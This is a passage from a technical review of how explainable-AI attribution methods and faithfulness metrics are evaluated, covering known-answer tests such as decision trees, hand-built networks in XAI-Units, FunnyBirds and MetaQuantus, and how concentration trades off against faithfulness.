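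They first tested the Pointing Game, a metric that counts how often the highest-rated pixel lies inside a box drawn around the object. They gave the top left pixel the same large weight for all ten digits. This raised every digit's score equally, so the predictions did not change and accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The Pointing Game score of the correct explanation fell from 100% to 0%, because the pixel with the largest contribution was now in an empty corner. That pixel does not affect which digit the model predicts, but it contributes most to each digit's score, which is what the attributions describe.

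Pixel flipping passes on linear models if it tracks the score of the class being explained. It can fail if it tracks accuracy, because accuracy also depends on the scores of the other classes. Suppose the score for "cat" is $4x_1 + 3x_2$, the score for "dog" is $5x_1$, and both features are 1. The model predicts "cat", by 7 to 5, and $x_1$ contributes most to the "cat" score. Removing $x_1$ leaves the prediction unchanged, at 3 to 0, while removing $x_2$ changes it to "dog", at 4 to 5. A test based on accuracy would therefore favour an explanation that wrongly ranks $x_2$ above $x_1$.

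Success on linear models does not carry over to deep networks. When Wang and Wang applied pixel flipping to ImageNet photographs, removing pixels at random initially lowered the score faster than removing those that Grad-CAM rated highest. To find out why, they removed a random sample of Grad-CAM's top pixels. This lowered the score more than following Grad-CAM's order or removing pixels from the whole image at random, so both the choice of region and the scattering of the removed pixels contributed to the fall. This bias towards scattered pixels is the opposite of the one Song and colleagues found with ROAR, which favours solid regions.

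Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, used decision trees. Their trees predicted a number that depends on how many circles, squares and crosses an image contains. A tree compares one pixel after another with a threshold, so anyone can read off which pixels led to a prediction. The explanation credits only those pixels, weighted by an impurity criterion, which measures how well a comparison separates the training examples. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues scored this explanation on 2,000 images with black backgrounds, then repeated the test with a second tree and textured backgrounds:

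| Metric | Score they expected | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

Only the set of pixels is certain to be correct, so their conclusion that all four metrics failed and are not reliable enough for real use is too strong. The impurity weights measure how useful a comparison was across the training data, which can differ greatly from its effect on one prediction. A correlation below 1 may therefore be the correct score for those weights.

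The expected scores are doubtful too. The best possible score for region perturbation depends on the model, and is 6 for the four-feature model. The infidelity scores mostly reflect the units of the explanations. The trees predict a number between −0.92 and 0.92, so their output can change by at most 1.84, and a map of zeros would have an infidelity of at most 3.4. An explanation with a score of 86 million must be predicting changes on a different scale.

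The drop in faithfulness correlation from 0.79 to 0.30 is more informative, because Miró-Nicolau and colleagues built both explanations in the same way. They attribute the drop to unfamiliar inputs, since a black patch stands out against a texture. They did not test any wrong explanations, so the study cannot show whether any metric would have ranked the right explanation above a wrong one. Neither they nor Wang and Wang measured sparseness or entropy complexity.

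### Unit tests with hand-built networks

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) test attribution methods on one model behaviour at a time, much as programmers use unit tests to check small pieces of software. They set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network has one known behaviour, such as computing a weighted sum or letting some features cancel the effect of others. They obtain the correct attributions by setting inputs to a baseline, usually 0, and score each method by its mean squared error against these.

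The table gives the errors of four methods on three of the hand-built networks, where lower is better:

| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Interacting features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 |
| LIME (plain regression) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 |

All four methods are correct on the weighted sum but differ on the harder cases, so a benchmark made only of additive models would have shown no difference between them.

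The tests also exposed a software problem. The output of one network does not depend on some of its inputs, so a correct method should assign them no importance, but DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on this network. Lee and colleagues traced the error to the Captum library, which applied a normalisation step at the wrong layer. Moving the step to the right layer reduced the error to 0. On an ordinary network, whose reasoning is unknown, an evaluator might have attributed the error to DeepLIFT itself.

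*XAI-Units* tests attribution methods but does not report whether the faithfulness metrics agree with the known errors. For the weighted sum, infidelity with single removals must agree, because it equals the mean squared error when features do not interact. Checking agreement for the other networks would require scoring the same maps with each metric and comparing the rankings. Lee and colleagues leave the complexity of explanations out of their benchmark, saying it may require user studies.

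### Birds with removable parts

To address the problem of unfamiliar inputs, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023, *FunnyBirds*) generated 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Because a computer draws the birds, it can leave out a beak without putting a grey patch in its place. The training images include birds with missing parts, labelled with every species that the remaining parts fit. Similarly, the definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires attributions to predict the effects of input changes of a kind that the model's training covered.

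Hesse and colleagues add up the attributions within each part and apply familiar tests. In one, they remove each part in turn and compute the rank correlation between the drops in output and the parts' attributions, much like the faithfulness estimate. In two others, they adapt sufficiency and comprehensiveness to count changes in the predicted species.

Across 24 combinations of network and explanation method, every method scored poorly on rank correlation, even though inputs with missing parts were familiar to the networks. Unfamiliar inputs are therefore not the only reason for poor faithfulness scores. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods find the important areas but cannot rank them reliably, or that a map with one number per part is too simple to explain the network.

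Redundancy may also be a factor. The 50 species come from 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so any four parts almost always identify the species. A network that had learned the task perfectly could therefore remain confident when one part is removed. The drops in output would then be small, and their order could depend on chance differences in training.

Like *XAI-Units*, *FunnyBirds* compares explanation methods rather than testing the metrics themselves. It includes neither the Gini index nor entropy, but it has a useful alternative called distractibility. A part or background object counts as unimportant if removing it lowers the output by less than 5%, and the metric penalises a map for each unimportant item it highlights. Leaving out unimportant items therefore improves a map's score, but leaving out important ones does not, whereas the Gini index rises in both cases.

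### Disturbing the model on purpose

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) tests metrics without relying on a known correct explanation. Its framework, MetaQuantus, makes either minor changes to the input or the network's weights, which leave the predicted class the same, or disruptive ones, which alter it. Minor changes should hardly affect a metric's scores or its ranking of attribution methods, while disruptive changes should make the scores worse. MetaQuantus combines four measures of this behaviour into an overall score from 0 to 1.

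This is the one design of the group that includes sparseness and entropy complexity. The table gives the results on ImageNet, averaged over changes to the input and to the network:

| Metric | Overall score | Ranks unchanged after minor changes | Scores worse after disruptive changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.70 | 71% | 72% |
| Sparseness | 0.64 | 87% | 53% |
| Entropy complexity | 0.56 | 100% | 17% |
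| Faithfulness correlation | 0.48 | 34% | 51% |

The experiment ranked three attribution methods, so random ranks would match a third of the time and random scores would get worse half the time. Faithfulness correlation did about as well as chance on both measures. Entropy gave the methods the same ranks after every minor change, but its scores seldom got worse when the prediction changed.

The low figure for entropy is not necessarily a fault, because a damaged network can have concentrated explanations, and a measure of concentration should reflect that.

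Even for faithfulness, the second requirement is questionable. MetaQuantus computes a new explanation for the altered network, and a good method should explain that network correctly too, so an ideal metric's score would not change. For example, if the weights of the four-feature model change from (4, 3, 2, 1) to (1, 5, 2, 3), input times gradient returns the new contributions, and its infidelity is 0 before and after. Pixel-flipping scores may change partly because the altered network gives the original class a different probability, which shifts the whole removal curve regardless of the explanation.

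Hedström, Bommer and colleagues warn that a good score does not make a metric valid. Pixel flipping scored best of the four metrics on ImageNet, but Wang and Wang found that it could rate random pixels above Grad-CAM on the same dataset.

### Whether the more concentrated map is the right one

*XAI-Units* offers some indirect evidence on this question, because Lee and colleagues ran LIME both with plain linear regression and with lasso regression, which applies an L1 penalty and so tends to produce sparser maps. The errors were:

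| Behaviour | Hand-built, plain | Hand-built, lasso | Trained, plain | Trained, lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Cancelling features | 0.179 | 0.092 | 0.253 | 0.113 |
| Interacting features | 0.099 | 0.090 | 0.104 | 0.093 |

The sparse version was about twice as accurate when some features cancelled others, but less accurate on the weighted sum, where all ten features count. On interacting features, the difference was much smaller than the variation between trials. These results fit the expectation that sparseness helps when many true attributions are zero and hurts when few are. The evidence is limited because it concerns one method, and the lasso also shrinks the coefficients it keeps, so sparseness may not be the only cause of the differences. Lee and colleagues did not measure how concentrated the maps were.

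The answer also depends on what counts as recovering the true features. Suppose a table has ten columns, and an explanation names either the two most important columns or all ten:

| Columns the model uses | Columns named | Named columns that the model uses | Used columns that are named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | 20% | 100% |
| 10 | 2 | 100% | 20% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

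The short list always has perfect precision because the model uses every column on it. Its recall, the share of the model's columns that it includes, drops to 20% when the model uses all ten, since the list contains only two of them. A known-answer test that measures only precision will therefore favour concentrated maps even for models that use many features.

Some tests on real photographs have this bias. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, build mosaics of four photographs, two of which show the class being explained. They assume that the evidence for a class lies mainly in its own photographs, so they count positive attributions there as correct and positive attributions elsewhere as errors. Their measures include precision and a version of recall that counts negative attributions in the class's photographs as misses, but not pixels left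 at zero. A map with one positive pixel in one of them and zeros everywhere else would score 100% on both measures.

Metrics for ordinary photographs can also favour or penalise sparse maps. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, found that a map's sparsity can significantly affect its scores. They compared eight methods on ImageNet, and the results for two of them show how far the verdicts can diverge. Lower is better in every column:

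| Method | Deletion | ROAD | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.059 | 0.292 | 96.85% |
| RISE | 0.134 | 0.170 | 14.02% |

Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score of the eight methods but the second worst ROAD score. Average drop multiplies the photograph by the map and measures how much of the class score is lost. A map with only a few bright pixels turns nearly the whole photograph black, so it will score badly even if those pixels are the right ones. RISE's broad, smooth maps leave more of the photograph visible.

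When a concentration score and a faithfulness score disagree, the known-answer tests are more reason to trust the faithfulness score, provided the model can handle the altered inputs. If a map became more concentrated only by losing noise, its faithfulness should have improved too. A decline in faithfulness suggests that the map also lost features the model uses. Agreement between the two scores is less reassuring when the faithfulness metric is deletion with a constant fill. A map of scattered bright pixels can score well on concentration because it is sparse, and on deletion because scattered gaps disrupt the network's predictions.

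### Whether simple models resemble trained ones

Vandersmissen and Oramas object that results on artificial datasets may not apply to realistic ones, which are much more complex. The data from *XAI-Units* support this objection. When Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same tasks, the error of Integrated Gradients on cancelling features was 0.060, compared with 0.175 for the hand-built network. They suspect that the hand-built network concentrates the cancellation in a few units whose gradients are zero, while a trained network spreads it over many.

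Hesse and colleagues compare their test on simple bird images to a laboratory experiment, which gives up realism to control the conditions. A method that cannot explain a network trained on these images is unlikely to do better on photographs. They recommend using such tests alongside benchmarks on natural images. Failing a simple test is stronger evidence than passing it, because success may not carry over to harder cases. Pixel flipping, for example, works on linear models but fails on deep networks.

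Trained networks pose a different difficulty, because we can know how the data were made without knowing what the network learned. Lee and colleagues trained networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. About 95% of the attributions for a convolutional network lay on the shape when every shape appeared equally often on every background, compared with about 50% when some shapes usually appeared on certain backgrounds. A test that treated the shape as the correct answer would give the attribution methods a lower score in the second case, although the network had probably learned to use the background.

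Wang and Wang altered photographs, too slightly for people to notice, so that an untrained network classified 99.96% of them correctly. The trained version of the network classified 72.23% of the original photographs correctly. Grad-CAM's maps for the untrained network did not follow the objects, and there was no reason to expect them to, since that network had never learned what the objects look like. High accuracy therefore does not establish that the labelled object is the correct explanation of a network's output.

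### Whether there is one correct attribution

Even complete knowledge of a model may not determine the correct attribution. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, generate data from a known formula:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $X_2$ has an average of 2. When $X_2 = 2$, the feature contributes 2 compared with a baseline of 0 and nothing compared with the average, but its gradient is 1 in both cases. Koenen and Wright argue that gradients are the wrong standard for judging methods that divide the output among the features, although some earlier tests used them for this.

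Interactions between features make the choice harder. Shapley sampling had no measurable error on the weighted sum in *XAI-Units* but an error of 0.073 on interacting features. Part of that error probably comes from a difference in definition, because Shapley values share a joint effect among the features involved, and the reference attributions may assign it differently. In the proof by Shanklin and colleagues, three metrics rank three different explanations best, even though every output used to compute the metrics is known.

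Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their rank correlation assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, which the real network may not do. They defend this assumption because most attribution methods also assign one number to each feature. The test therefore shows whether a map correctly describes the effect of removing a single part, but not of removing several parts together.

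Another reply is to accept more than one correct answer. Hesse and colleagues list every set of parts that is enough to identify a species and compare the highlighted parts with the set they match best. If either of two features is enough to identify a bird, an explanation that highlights only one still gets full marks. A map that highlights the whole bird also gets full marks, so they combine this score with distractibility, which penalises maps for highlighting unimportant parts. But when either feature can replace the other, distractibility may count both as unimportant.
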